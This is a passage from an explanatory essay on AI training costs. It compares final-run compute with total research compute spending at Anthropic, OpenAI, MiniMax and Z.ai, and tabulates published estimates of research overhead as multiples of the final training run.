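Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). A run of 10^26 FLOPs would cost $225 million by the formula, or about 2 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest presumably goes to serving customers, but developers also spend far more on research than on the runs that produce their models.

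Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final runs of released models. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, with an estimated 22.6 percent going to final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million over a year, with an estimated 12.3 percent going to final runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic text generation, and unreleased models.

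Estimates of this overhead go back to the 2020 guide, in which Sharir and colleagues gave two prices for each BERT model. The first covered a single run. The second was twenty times higher and covered two configurations with ten runs each. They called for repeats because every run contains some randomness and nobody knows the best settings in advance. The table compares the published estimates as multiples of the final run.

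| Source | What it counts | Multiple of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Sharir and colleagues, BERT | Two configurations, ten runs each | 20 |
| Sharir and colleagues, T5-11B | Two or three large runs and hundreds of small ones | about 8 |
| Cottier and colleagues | Experiments, failures, testing and fine-tuning for one model | 1.2 to 4 |
| Denain and Wu, OpenAI | All research compute in 2024 | about 10 |
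| Denain and Wu, Z.ai | All research compute in a year | about 8 |
| Denain and Wu, MiniMax | All research compute in a year | about 4 |

Sharir and colleagues described the multiple of 20 as an upper bound, and it applied to models cheap enough to train repeatedly. They also noted that a lab can save a lot of money by running most of its experiments on small models, as their guess for T5 assumes. Labs use scaling laws for this, since a model like GPT-6 Astra would be too expensive to train twenty times. The company-wide multiples are still high because they cover all of a company's research, including work on later models, whereas Cottier and colleagues' range covers only the work that went into one model.

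The company figures are shares of spending. A chip-hour spent on research probably does less arithmetic than one spent on a final run, because experiments fail, sit idle and need debugging. Final runs would therefore take a larger share of FLOPs than the 10 to 23 percent they take of spending.

MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that a company behind the leaders might need less research because it can copy what already works, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends on Hailuo 02, a video model whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, close to the other two companies, but this understates the share because the total still includes research spending on video.
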